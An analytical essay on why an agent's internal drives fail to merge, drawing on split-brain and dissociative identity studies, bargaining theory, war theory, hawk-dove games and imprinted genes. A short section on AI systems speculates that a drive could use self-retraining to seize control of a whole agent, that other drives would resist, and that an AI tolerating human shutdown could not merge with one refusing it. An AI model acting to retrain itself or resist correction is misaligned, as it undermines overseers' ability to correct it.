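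One could defend a barrier between drives on similar grounds. Someone whose desire to please salespeople is easy to exploit might want to stop that desire from influencing decisions about her pension. But if the barrier serves all her drives better than any alternative, she is no more divided than the surgeon who ignores her family during operations.

### Where the contexts meet

A capable agent would find it hard to keep two contexts entirely separate. The office worker draws on the same bank account and the same hours in both places. She remembers both, makes plans that include both, and can reflect on her habits. Any of these could lead her to compare the two prices.

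She has to share money and time between work and home, but this may not reveal the problem, because her bank balance combines the effects of all her choices without showing which were bad. Sharing can even increase the waste. If paying for housework leaves her short of money, the obvious remedy at work is more overtime. She has to work three hours at $20 an hour to cover the $60 she pays to save one hour of housework, so she ends up with the same amount of money and two fewer hours.

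Long plans threaten the separation more seriously. Suppose she wants to take three months off next year. She has to estimate her overtime pay and her household spending together, but a budget that lists only totals, such as $1,000 for overtime and $3,000 for housework, can still hide the inconsistency because it doesn't show the value of an hour. But if she asks how to save more without giving up any free time, she will find the answer by comparing what she gets for an hour with what she pays for one. Good planning consists largely of such questions, so an agent that plans well over both contexts will probably find a gain as large and simple as hers.

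Memory is a less dependable link between contexts, since people can store a fact and fail to recall it when it would be useful. Elga and Rayo describe a man named Jack who immediately remembers that his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when someone mentions her name, but struggles to answer when asked who lives in 23-H. An agent with a memory like Jack's could retain everything that happened in both contexts and still not recall one while acting in the other. Written records and deliberate searches make this separation harder to sustain, and a capable agent can use both.

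An agent that is in both contexts at once may still not compare its drives. Egan discusses Ron, a chess player who plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. Although he does both in the same room at the same time, he draws on one set of beliefs to play and another to advise. Drives could also be separated by task. In that case, someone answering a work email from the couch would still sell an hour of their time for $20 and, a minute later, pay $60 to avoid the laundry.

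Drives can also stay separate despite reflection if the agent never considers the right question, or considers it only when one drive is active. Kokotajlo describes a company that cites its lofty humanitarian mission in every major decision and won't do anything blatantly at odds with it. When it is debatable what the mission requires, however, the company picks the most profitable option it can justify. Its managers may discuss the mission constantly without ever discovering a conflict, because the drive toward profit influences how they resolve every doubtful case. A general ability to reflect does not help much if reflection depends on context in this way.

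In a debate about AI systems, *Contra “Strong Coherence”* describes values as contextual influences on decisions and doubts that intelligent systems will come to maximise a single fixed utility function. One reader replied that agents would tend to resolve explicit inconsistencies over time, at least in matters they currently care about, but would not want to become utility maximisers in every respect, because that would require modifying themselves against their existing preferences. Another objected that agents with changeable values might still build something outside themselves that was more coherent. The office worker could do this on a small scale with a spreadsheet that compares what she pays for an hour with what she earns for one, without changing how she feels about overtime or laundry.

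An agent can merge its drives only where it has discovered that they conflict, and there may be very many pairs of contexts to check. An office worker who has corrected the dollar value she puts on an hour of her time might still pay too much to avoid small risks when she travels and too little when she drives to work. If she keeps encountering new contexts, new inconsistencies may appear as fast as she removes old ones. Separate contexts could therefore preserve many small divisions in a capable agent, especially if the divisions concern goods that have no common unit such as dollars or hours.

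Separation between contexts is a much weaker explanation for a large conflict that comes up in the agent's plans every week, because a capable agent will probably notice it. If the conflict persists after the agent has noticed it and seen what both drives could gain, the drives are no longer separate, and something else must be keeping the agent divided.

### When surgeons separate the hemispheres

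Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a callosotomy, in which they cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. This physically separates systems that normally share information. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic demonstration. Researchers show a patient the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but when asked to draw with the left hand, draws a fire. Neither response combines the words into "hot dog". This closely resembles Lewis's description of fragments, since each hemisphere handles its own information but nothing draws on both.

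The split sometimes affects action as well as perception. Soon after such operations, clinicians have seen patients' hands work against each other, with one hand undoing buttons the other has just done up, for example. This is the closest split-brain research comes to showing two drives in conflict, but the conflict does not usually seem to last. The review *Split-Brain* reports that, apart from anecdotal incidents early in recovery, patients behave normally in social situations and say they feel unchanged. It adds that nobody has systematically observed their behaviour outside experiments in great detail, so occasional conflicts could have gone unnoticed.

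People can behave ordinarily after their hemispheres are surgically separated even if two sets of drives have not negotiated an agreement. The hemispheres spent years in the same person before surgery and may want the same things. They still share a body and a home, and each can observe the consequences of what the other does. One hemisphere might also control most everyday actions. Any of these would explain why the hands stop fighting, but each has different implications for whether drives can stay divided.

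In *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. The patients could report the presence and location of an object anywhere in their field of vision, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. They had much more trouble comparing an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception without creating two conscious agents. This interpretation is controversial, but the results suggest that the control of responses can remain fairly unified when perceptual information does not.

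Connections deeper in the brain may help to explain why patients still behave in a unified way after their corpus callosum is cut. The imaging study *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* discusses a patient whose hemispheres still showed coordinated activity in some networks about four decades after the operation. The patient could also match shapes across the midline of the visual field. The study suggests that connections below the cortex maintain this coordination, possibly through the cerebellum. Cutting the corpus callosum therefore does not completely isolate the hemispheres, so the patients' behaviour cannot show what two fully isolated systems would do.

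Bekir and colleagues examined how much of the corpus callosum is enough to prevent a split. They compared three patients who had no remaining corpus callosum with BT, a man who retained only about a centimetre of it at the back, in a region called the splenium. On the standard view, different parts of the corpus callosum carry different kinds of information, and the splenium carries mainly visual information. The researchers therefore expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but to fail tests of touch, language and spatial skill.

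In one test, researchers touched a finger on one of a blindfolded patient's hands, and the patient had to indicate the corresponding finger on the other hand. They counted a patient as disconnected on a task if the patient did better than chance when one hemisphere could do the whole task, but no better than chance when information had to cross between hemispheres. The three patients with complete cuts showed signs of disconnection. BT showed none in any domain and performed as if his corpus callosum were intact.

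This result comes from a single patient, BT. He had his operation at 22 and was first assessed 70 months later, while the others had between 6 and 34 months to recover, so his brain had more time to reorganise. Bekir and colleagues think this reorganisation may explain how so few fibres could have such a large effect.

If a centimetre of tissue can carry enough information to unify perception, touch and language, a lack of connections is unlikely to keep drives apart in a healthy brain. In ordinary people, drives that are active only in certain contexts more likely depend on what a situation brings to mind. But the experiments mostly measured whether one hemisphere could use information available to the other. They did not establish that the hemispheres wanted different outcomes. If two drives did have different goals, better communication between them might make them conflict more often.

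### Memory between identities

Dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, might seem a clearer case of drives that are never active together. People with this diagnosis have two or more apparently distinct identities, and they often say that one identity cannot remember what happened to another. If that were literally true, each identity would lack the information to compare its choices with those of the others.

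In *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012) tested eleven patients for amnesia between identities. They used a concealed information task to look for signs that someone recognises a detail they say they don't know, such as a slower response to it than to an unfamiliar detail. The details came from the patients' own lives, and each patient was tested in an identity that reported amnesia. The researchers also tested 27 ordinary participants and 23 people who pretended to have the disorder. The pretenders are a useful comparison because they certainly have the memories they claim to lack.

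Marsh, Dorahy, Huntjens and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, report that earlier research had indicated that memories do transfer between identities. They designed further tests with 19 patients with dissociative identity disorder and 16 people simulating it. Each participant received one short story in one identity and a different story in another, and imagined being in the situations described. The researchers also recruited people without the disorder and gave some of them all the information and others only part of it, to provide a standard for real ignorance.

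Patients may sincerely experience a memory as inaccessible, or as belonging to somebody else, while it still influences their responses, so evidence of transfer does not mean that they are lying about their amnesia. But the evidence counts against the idea that a complete barrier to information keeps the identities apart. If the identities behave differently even though information passes between them, the patients resemble Kokotajlo's employee, who knows about the activists' cause while at work but doesn't act on it.

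Memory tests cannot show whether the identities have conflicting drives, because two identities could want the same outcome or different ones whether or not they share memories. To test for conflicting drives, researchers could ask each identity how much money it would accept to give up an hour and how much it would pay to gain one. If the answers allowed a trade that both would accept, the researchers could then show both prices to each identity. If the prices moved closer together, the separation between the identities had probably kept them apart. If the prices did not change, something else would have to explain the gap, perhaps the difficulty of reaching an agreement or of trusting the other identity to keep it.

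## The cost of reaching and enforcing an internal agreement

Drives that have met may still fail to merge because reaching and enforcing an agreement would take more effort than the agreement is worth. The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, implies that this would not happen if bargaining were free. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) states that if agents are rational and transaction costs are zero, they will allocate resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights to those resources at the start. In a single mind, the equivalent of a right is control over behaviour. Whichever drive controlled the teacher's evenings at first, her drives toward work and rest would keep trading until no further change could benefit both. This would end her internal division, but the theorem needs extra assumptions to show that the drives would reach the same result from either starting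 point. Without them, how much of the evening goes to rest could depend on which drive had control at first.

John and David will keep their vetoes if bargaining over the pizza contract costs each of them more than the 0.1 he would gain from it. Changing the odds of the coin toss shifts some of the gain from one to the other, but it can't make the contract worthwhile for both. Twice John's gain plus David's is at most 0.3, and twice John's cost plus David's is more than that.

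How often the gain recurs also matters. If John and David share a pizza every week and a single negotiation covers all of them, each gains 5.2 over a year, which far exceeds a negotiation cost of 0.2. But if each has to check every week that the other is keeping his word, the cost of checking recurs with every pizza. A capable agent plans over long periods, so a one-time cost can preserve division only where the stakes are small or the issue rarely comes up. A lasting division over something important requires a recurring cost, or an obstacle that prevents agreement even when negotiation has no cost.

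### Bargaining over hidden values

One such obstacle is that neither party knows how much the other stands to gain. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows their own value for the object, but only the probabilities of the other's possible values. Ideally, they would trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, neither would expect to lose by taking part, and neither would gain by misstating their value. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the two ranges of values overlap, and every value in them is possible, no bargaining procedure can achieve all of this without an outside subsidy.

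Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, and then by 1/3 on average, so trading whenever it is higher creates an average gain of 1/6. Honesty is safe if, whenever they trade, the buyer pays the seller's stated value and the seller receives the buyer's stated value, because neither can get a better price by lying. But each of them then receives the whole gain from the trade, so together they expect 1/3 when trading creates only 1/6. Somebody else has to provide the missing 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no honest and efficient procedure can work with a smaller subsidy.

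Without a subsidy, the best they can do is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trading at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. A seller who values the object at 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52, while a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although both would have gained from a price of 0.5.

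Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate that this rule produces an average gain of 9/64, which is 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gain. Even a take-it-or-leave-it price of 1/2 achieves 75%. The rule prevents 7/16 of worthwhile trades, but they are the ones with the least to gain. Hidden values therefore explain many small missed gains better than a few large ones.

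The result also depends on each side having many possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile trade happens and nobody has a reason to lie. Two drives that each push either very hard or hardly at all might settle their differences with a similarly simple rule.

Starting positions matter more when values are hidden than in Coase's setting. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found that when the parties' private gains and losses are uniformly distributed and their preferences meet some standard conditions, the most efficient procedure is always biased towards the status quo. A drive that already controls the teacher's evenings would keep some that it ought to trade away. Trading several things at once doesn't necessarily help. Figueroa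 (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, considers two parties who each own a different asset, much as one drive might control the teacher's evenings and another her weekends. They can overcome the problem only if the assets are complements, meaning each is worth more to someone who also has the other.

### Why rational parties fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things both sides value. Suppose two sides have $100 to divide, but can instead pay $20 each to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole amount. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The same question applies to the teacher's guilty evenings, since a timetable would have served both of her drives better.

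Fearon finds three reasons rational parties might fight: they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, they can't commit to a bargain, or they can't divide what they are fighting over.

Private information can prevent agreement by making both sides too confident. If each is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy them both. But drives in one person share a memory of which one usually wins, so they should not disagree about their relative strength for long. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) cites a similar observation by Fearon about civil wars. After a few years of fighting, each side usually understands what the other can do, so private information is a poor explanation for why the war continues.

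Memory may be a less reliable guide to how much is at stake for each drive. The teacher remembers feeling exhausted last Tuesday. But if feeling exhausted has regularly got her out of grading, she may have learned to feel more exhausted than her need for rest justifies, without any part of her intending to deceive. She could check by noticing whether the exhaustion disappears when a friend calls, or by comparing how she feels the morning after different kinds of evening. Since a capable agent can make such checks, private information probably can't sustain a large internal conflict for years.

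Sharing a memory does much less to help drives commit to a bargain. Each can easily detect when the other has broken it, but that doesn't enforce it. Powell shows that parties who know everything about each other may still fight if power shifts quickly between them. Suppose a fight would permanently decide who controls a territory and destroy a fifth of its value. The weaker side has a 30% chance of winning today and will have a 60% chance next year. Whatever it promises now, next year it will be able to insist on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the territory, leaving the other side with 52%. Fighting today would give the stronger side an expected 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, so it will fight if it cares enough about the future. If the weaker side's chance were to rise only to 50%, the stronger side could keep 60% by waiting, and they could settle.

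Power can shift between drives within hours. The teacher's drive toward work may be strong enough on Sunday to plan her week but too weak by Tuesday evening to make her follow the plan. People often fail to bind their future selves in this way. Powell's mechanism suggests that a drive with a temporary advantage will try to make it permanent, for example by having her give away the television on Sunday. If that worked, the drive toward work would control her evenings from then on. For division to last, something must also stop each drive from making its advantage permanent. The drives would then keep taking turns because neither could rely on the other's promises.

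### Stakes that nobody can divide or undo

Fearon thinks indivisible stakes are a weaker explanation than the other two. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but parties can often take turns, compensate each other or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Sharing should be even easier for drives, since most of what they compete for, such as evenings, money and attention, can be divided into small amounts.

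Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If one side would win an indivisible prize with probability p, and the fight would destroy a fraction d of the prize's value, that side can expect p(1 − d) from fighting. A lottery with the same odds would destroy nothing, so that side could expect p. The other side would gain in the same way, so both prefer the lottery, provided the loser will accept the result.

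In response to John Wentworth and David Lorell's pizza argument, a reader imagined the two of them slowly dying on a desert island, where a boat may arrive that can save only one. If neither cares about the other, neither will agree to let the other be rescued, and the reader expected that one would kill the other. Drawing lots today would give them the same chances without the killing, but the loser would have nothing more to lose by breaking the agreement when the boat arrived.

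The same reader raised a separate problem about irreversible choices. The pizza contract works because John and David can make up for the anchovy they lose in one exchange by gaining it in another. If one of the exchanges would require bringing a dead man back to life, nobody will ever offer it, and no choice of odds can balance the losses with gains. A reply in the same discussion conceded that in such cases the pair could still complete their preferences without losing anything, but would gain nothing by doing so.

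Few conflicts within one mind resemble the rescue boat, because a drive that loses one decision usually survives to influence the next. Deciding whether to have a child may come closer, since there is no partial option and having a child can't be reversed. Such a choice prolongs division mainly while it remains open. If each drive can block a final decision but neither can force one, a person may postpone the choice for years and be unable to plan properly for life with or without a child.

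### Costs within a single mind

A mind lacks some of the institutions that make bargaining easier between people. Powell compares a lottery between states to arbitration between companies in a contract dispute. Arbitration saves both companies the cost of a trial, but only if the loser can't ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. A mind has no separate court to make its agreements binding. The teacher can ask a friend to hold her to her timetable, but if she relies on herself alone, the drive that has to honour the agreement on Tuesday may also decide whether she has broken it.

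Drives also have no money to pay each other. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the buyer pays the seller in a currency they both value, whereas a drive can offer only control over some other part of the person's behaviour. There is no common unit for comparing the drives' strength either. The teacher can still recognise a bargain that benefits both drives, but she will find it harder to choose among several. For instance, John and David can't say which odds of the coin toss would divide their gain equally.

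The work of reaching agreement grows quickly with the number of drives. An agent with n drives has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to reconcile, which is 45 pairs for ten drives and 4,950 for a hundred. At ten minutes a pair, a hundred drives would take 825 hours, during which the agent could not act on any of them. If the agent instead used one drive as a common standard, as shops price everything in dollars, it would need only 99 comparisons, which would take 16.5 hours. The office worker can do this for many of her choices by settling on a dollar value for an hour, but she would find it much harder to put honesty and friendship on the same scale.

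Even a careful agreement will leave some situations out. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) argue that the cost of writing contracts can't fully explain these gaps, because people often omit events that are easy to foresee and describe. They argue that a clause about one situation can also make it harder to renegotiate in another. Each side treats whichever clause favours it as the standard of fairness, and a side that feels cheated does only what the contract strictly requires. Suppose the teacher's timetable excuses her from grading when she has a headache. On an evening when she is upset but has no headache, she might argue that the exception should cover her, or that she would have listed being upset if she had meant to include it. The decision might have been easier if the timetable had no exceptions. The paper models buyers and sellers, but if drives behave similarly,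 an agent could sensibly merge them for ordinary situations and leave them unreconciled in unusual ones.

Research on cognitive control, the ability to direct one's thoughts and actions toward a chosen task, suggests another burden. Researchers including Amitai Shenhav, Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen have studied why concentration feels effortful and why people can do so few demanding tasks at once. In the Stroop task, people see a word such as "red" printed in green ink and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word and naming the ink both lead to saying a colour, so the two processes interfere, and people must hold back the habit of reading.

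In neural network models, this kind of interference results from a trade-off. A network learns several tasks faster when they use the same internal representations, because practice on one helps with the others, but it then can't perform them simultaneously without mixing them up. Separate representations allow it to do several tasks at once, but it learns them more slowly. On this account, control prevents interference by restricting the network to one task at a time, and people exert control where they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks.

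If drives also rely on shared representations, it would be harder to weigh two of them at every decision than to let the situation select one. That would favour an if-else compromise. But findings about tasks may not extend to drives, and a merged agent wouldn't need to consult both drives each time. Once the office worker has settled on $40 for an hour, she has only one price to remember at work and at home. The effort of control is therefore a better reason not to work out a merger than to abandon one.

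### Could artificial agents merge cheaply?

Many of these costs may apply only to people. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AI systems with cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but makes it more expensive to ensure that managers serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AI systems, which could create a third system to act for them both.

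Wei Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), arguing that AI systems will probably coordinate much more easily than people, and on a larger scale, for example by combining their utility functions. Dai was writing about separate systems, but the argument seems at least as strong for drives within one system, which already share hardware and memory. After a merger, neither party remains to break the agreement, so it needs no further enforcement. But Dai also noted that an AI system that lets people shut it down or change how it works could not merge with one that doesn't. Even systems that coordinate easily could therefore stay separate if one of them has a condition it can't trade away.

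*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) argues that AI systems may not have explicit utility functions, in which case saying they could merge them is little better than saying people could. The post also expresses doubt that systems could learn to trust each other by reading each other's code, which it compares to people coordinating by looking at one another's brain scans. The systems would first need to understand much better how neural networks work.

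A system might be able to merge two drives without writing its goals down as formulas. If it could find the parts of its network that evaluate outcomes according to each drive, it could pursue a weighted average of the two evaluations. This would fail if its goals were too entangled with its other abilities to isolate, which seems more likely if the drives share representations with each other and with everything else the network does. Competition might make systems with easily separated goals more common, because they could merge and coordinate better than their rivals, but this wouldn't help a system with entangled goals merge its own drives.

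Such a system might instead retrain itself on examples of the trade-offs it wanted to make, without locating its drives. But someone would have to choose the examples, and that choice would determine how much weight each drive received. If the system chose them while one drive was in control, that drive could use the retraining to take control of the whole agent. The other drives would therefore have a reason to resist even a merger that was very easy to carry out.

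## Drives that can defend their own domain

When drives can't agree, even one that would probably win sole control does better to leave its rival alone if a failed attempt would harm it enough. The rival then has a defended domain. In the pizza case, David could do better by holding out for sole control, but that assumed a failed attempt would leave him no worse off.

### The hawk-dove game

Biologists have a simple model of this, which they use to explain why many animals respect each other's territory. In the hawk-dove game, two animals meet over a prize worth V. A hawk fights for the prize, and a dove retreats from any opponent that fights. A hawk therefore takes the whole prize from a dove, while two doves share it. Two hawks fight, and in the classic version each has an even chance of winning V or of losing and paying a cost C. Each hawk's average payoff is then

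(V − C)/2.

If V = 2 and C = 6, two hawks average −2 each.

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no mutant can outperform once a whole population has adopted them. If a resource is worth V = 2 and losing a fight does harm C = 6, always fighting isn't stable, because hawks, which always fight, average −2 against each other, while a dove, which never fights, gets 0 among them. Never fighting isn't stable either, because a hawk among doves gets 2 and the doves get 1 by sharing. If nothing distinguishes the two animals, the stable strategy is to fight with probability V/C, which here is one time in three (*Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*). Each animal then averages 2/3, less than the 1 it would get if both always shared.

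Animals can do better if one of them already holds the territory. Suppose each follows the rule "fight if owner, yield if intruder", which biologists call the bourgeois strategy. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* describes the standard assumption that each animal is the owner half the time. Two animals that follow the rule never fight, so each gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1. Against an animal that follows the rule, a hawk gains 2 as owner but loses 2 on average as intruder, for an overall average of 0. A dove shares the territory as owner, which gives it 1, and gets 0 as intruder, for an average of 0.5. Because both average less than 1, neither hawks nor doves can spread in a population that follows the rule.

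The rule fails when the prize is worth more than the harm from losing. The table shows each strategy's average payoff against an opponent that follows the ownership rule.

| Strategy | V = 2, C = 6 | V = 6, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fight if owner, yield if intruder | 1 | 3 |
| Always fight | 0 | 4 |
| Never fight | 0.5 | 1.5 |

When V exceeds C, an intruder gains on average even by fighting an owner, so the winning strategy is to always fight. For drives, this corresponds to capture, provided the winner can keep what it has won.

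The same calculation shows why a stronger drive might hold back. An intruder that wins with probability p has an expected payoff of pV − (1 − p)C from a fight, which is positive only if p is greater than C/(V + C). With V = 2 and C = 6, the threshold is 75%. An intruder with a 70% chance of winning has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, so it should leave the owner alone even though it would probably win.

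However, the intruder should hold back only if the owner would actually fight. The weaker owner in this example has a 30% chance of winning and an expected payoff of −3.6 from fighting, so once the intruder attacks, the owner does better to give way. An intruder that knew the owner would give way would attack. A weak drive is therefore safer if its resistance is automatic, like panic, which begins before the person can work out whether resisting is worthwhile.

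The model also leaves open which drive should control which situations. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, a study of how reputations deter attacks, notes that the opposite rule, under which owners yield and intruders fight, is also stable, although it is almost nonexistent in nature. To explain why the opposite rule is so rare, theorists have to add a real difference between owners and intruders, such as how much each values the territory. Drives probably differ in this way too. Rest is worth more to the teacher at night than at noon, so a rule that gives the night to rest doesn't have to be arbitrary.

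### The prize and the cost in a single mind

For a drive, V would be how much more of its preferred outcome it would get by controlling behaviour in the disputed situation, and C would be what it lost by trying and failing. Suppose the teacher forces herself to grade on an evening she normally spends resting, but gives up after two papers and is too tired to teach well the next day. The drive toward work then gets less of its preferred outcome at school, where it is usually in control. Ownership would be a feature of the situation, such as the time or place, that determines which drive normally controls her behaviour.

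Maynard Smith's *Asymmetric games* assumes that both contestants know for certain which of them is the owner. The boundaries between drives' domains are often less clear. A work email that arrives while the teacher is on the couch is about her job but comes during her evening, so it could start a conflict even if both drives would otherwise keep to their own domains.

C also depends on what a drive has to lose. If the drive toward work controls the teacher's days, it risks losing them by fighting over her evenings. A drive that controls nothing has less reason to avoid a fight. We would therefore expect a stable division to leave each drive in control of something it could lose by fighting.

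Planning further ahead makes takeovers more tempting. If control of the evenings is worth 2 a week and a single fight could secure it for a year, the winner gains 104 and loses only 6 in the fight. A defended domain can last in a capable agent only if the losing drive can keep harming the winner after it has lost. If it could make the winner worse off by 3 every week, the evenings would no longer be worth taking. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1978, in a passage that *The multiple self* quotes, that this doesn't require much strength, because even if one self is in command most of the time, the wayward self needs only occasional control to ruin the other's plans.

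Drives can take turns controlling a person without either one defending a domain. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes people who are warriors by day and romantics by night, and who make considerate plans in one mood for the other. Someone like this who expects to want a late film asks for a hotel room with a television. Schelling was interested in the person who expects to want the film but asks for a room without a television, because their daytime self has strong preferences about what happens while the other self is in command.

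Even a peaceful division can waste opportunities. Suppose rest controls the teacher's evenings and work controls her afternoons. One evening before reports are due is worth 5 to work and 1 to rest, while one afternoon after exams is worth 5 to rest and 1 to work. Swapping the two would benefit each drive by 4. But suppose that if rest gives up one evening, there is a 10% risk that work will keep the evenings permanently, and rest would then lose 50. Rest's expected loss of 5 is greater than its gain of 4, so the swap doesn't happen. Defence can therefore keep the teacher divided in the sense that needs explaining, even if her drives never openly fight.

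### Ways a drive could resist

A drive could defend its domain by blocking an action. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (Sotala, 2019) models the mind as a planner, which looks for the best available action, and "protectors", which override the planner when its choice resembles something that once ended badly. *Resolving internal conflicts requires listening to what parts want* (Ngo) similarly describes parts of a person that carry out protective strategies learned from experience, especially in childhood. Both draw on internal family systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a person as a collection of parts.

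Sotala's example is Eric, who grew up in a home where it was unsafe to disagree. As an adult he still agrees to everything, which leaves him no time for his own needs. He can't bring himself to refuse, so he starts avoiding situations where people might ask him for something. When that isn't enough, he becomes exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable reason for not doing what he promised. Saying no to a few requests would serve him much better, but the original protector blocks that option and the planner has no direct access to the protector's goal, so new defences form around the old one.

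Sotala connects this to a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Several systems send them competing "bids" for control of movement, and the winning system suppresses the others. Someone eating in a restaurant doesn't flee at every noise, because hunger's successful bid inhibits the system that responds to threats. If predators burst through the window, the threat system's bid becomes strong enough to reverse this. In this model, the system already controlling behaviour has an advantage over its rivals, much like an owner in the hawk-dove game.

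A drive could also influence what the person thinks about. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post written under Ngo's mentorship, argues that preferences are usually inactive and come to mind mainly when something threatens them, just as people rarely think about their temperature until they are too hot or cold. Its example is Bob, a vegan who also wants to be a good family member. The two preferences rarely conflict, but they do when his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whichever preference loses, Bob feels guilty, and the guilt keeps it on his mind. If he eats the chicken, he may later donate to an animal charity. Distress can help a drive recover some of what it lost, and the prospect of distress can deter the other drive from taking over in the first place. But Bob might instead decide that his family are disappointing anyway, and then his preference for pleasing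 them would lose influence.

Excuses work by making a situation seem to belong to a different drive's domain. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) recalls allowing himself tobacco only after the evening meal. The rule worked well, but it led to tortured reasoning on Thanksgiving afternoon and on flights west across the Atlantic, when the afternoon seemed never to end. He also ate many token sandwiches before driving home from skiing. He never openly broke the rule, because he could count a sandwich as dinner. Schelling thought clear lines were the best protection against such gradual encroachment, and that a limit of zero cigarettes was easier to enforce than a flexible ration. Clear lines are important in the theory of personal rules, which treats self-control as a bargain between a person's present and future selves.

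Deception works between people but mostly not within one person. Schelling points out how hard it is to hide something from yourself and then forget where you put it, especially if you will legitimately need it later. A doctor could falsely tell a smoker that the next cigarette would be fatal, but the smoker couldn't convince himself of the same lie. Drives that share a memory would therefore have to rely more on selective attention and convenient interpretation than on outright lies.

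### What has evidence behind it

Most of these examples are illustrations or personal reports. Eric and Bob are invented, and Schelling drew on his own habits and those of people he knew. He claimed only that people act as if they had several selves, although he wondered whether they literally do. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, Sotala calls the therapy's model the best one he has for what it describes, "even if not completely correct". Patients may find it helpful to talk to a protective part, but that doesn't show that the part is a separate agent with its own goal. Ngo compares the therapy to exposure treatment for phobias, which shows a person that what they fear is less dangerous than they had learned to believe. Such treatment could work by correcting that belief, whether or not any part of the person had been defending it.

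Experiments on habits provide firmer evidence that a behaviour can persist after it stops serving an animal's current goals. A review by Redgrave and colleagues, which Sotala quotes, distinguishes goal-directed behaviour, which depends on the value of the predicted outcome, from habits, which cues trigger more directly. Rats under chronic stress keep responding in the same way even after the value of the outcome has changed. This persistence could be simple inertia rather than defence. Similarly, a trained behaviour in a neural network might survive retraining without any part of the network protecting it.

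Researchers could distinguish defence from habit by changing how much a new behaviour threatens the old one. Suppose the teacher grades for ten minutes on two evenings, but before the second she announces that she will grade every evening from now on. If her resistance comes from habit alone, the ten minutes should be about equally hard both times. If a drive is defending the evening, her fatigue or excuses should be worse after the announcement. Ordinary dread of a long commitment would have a similar effect, so researchers would also need to check whether the resistance eased when she was credibly guaranteed that most of her evenings would stay free.

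Another difficulty is Sotala's suggestion that the competition between bids may amount to an implicit expected utility calculation, in which protectors have extra weight because they guard against especially bad outcomes. If so, someone who fails to change a habit may be choosing sensibly given everything their mind has learned, and the apparent conflict would be a weighted compromise. Eric would then count as divided only if he had failed to make some change that would satisfy both his need for safety and his need for time.

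### Conflict between genes in one organism

The best-documented case of lasting conflict inside an organism involves imprinted genes, a small number of genes for which only the mother's copy or only the father's copy is active. The evolutionary biologist David Haig explains imprinting by how much each parent's genes benefit when an offspring takes resources from its mother. A mother is equally related to all her offspring, but a father may be unrelated to those she has with other males. Genes from the father therefore gain more from making an offspring grow at the expense of its siblings.

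In mice, the father's copy of the Igf2 gene produces a growth factor, while the mother's copy of the Igf2r gene produces a receptor that removes it. Mice without a working paternal copy of Igf2 weigh about 60% of normal at birth. Mice without a working maternal copy of Igf2r grow too large and usually die around the time of birth. Normal mice are between these sizes because the two genes work against each other. They could presumably reach the same size with less of both proteins, so the conflict wastes resources.

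Neither side can win permanently, partly because the imprints change every generation. A gene that a male inherited from his mother carries a paternal imprint when he passes it to his own offspring. The sides are also closely matched, since an offspring gets half its genes from each parent.

Selfish genes show how enforced unity can arise instead. Normally, each of an animal's two copies of a gene gets into half of its sperm or eggs. Some genes get into more than half, for example by destroying sperm that don't carry them, and they can spread even if they make the animal less fertile. Egbert Leigh argued in 1971 that the rest of the genome would combine, like a parliament, to suppress them. Genes elsewhere in the genome are harmed by a selfish gene and don't benefit from its spread, so a mutation that suppresses it tends to spread.

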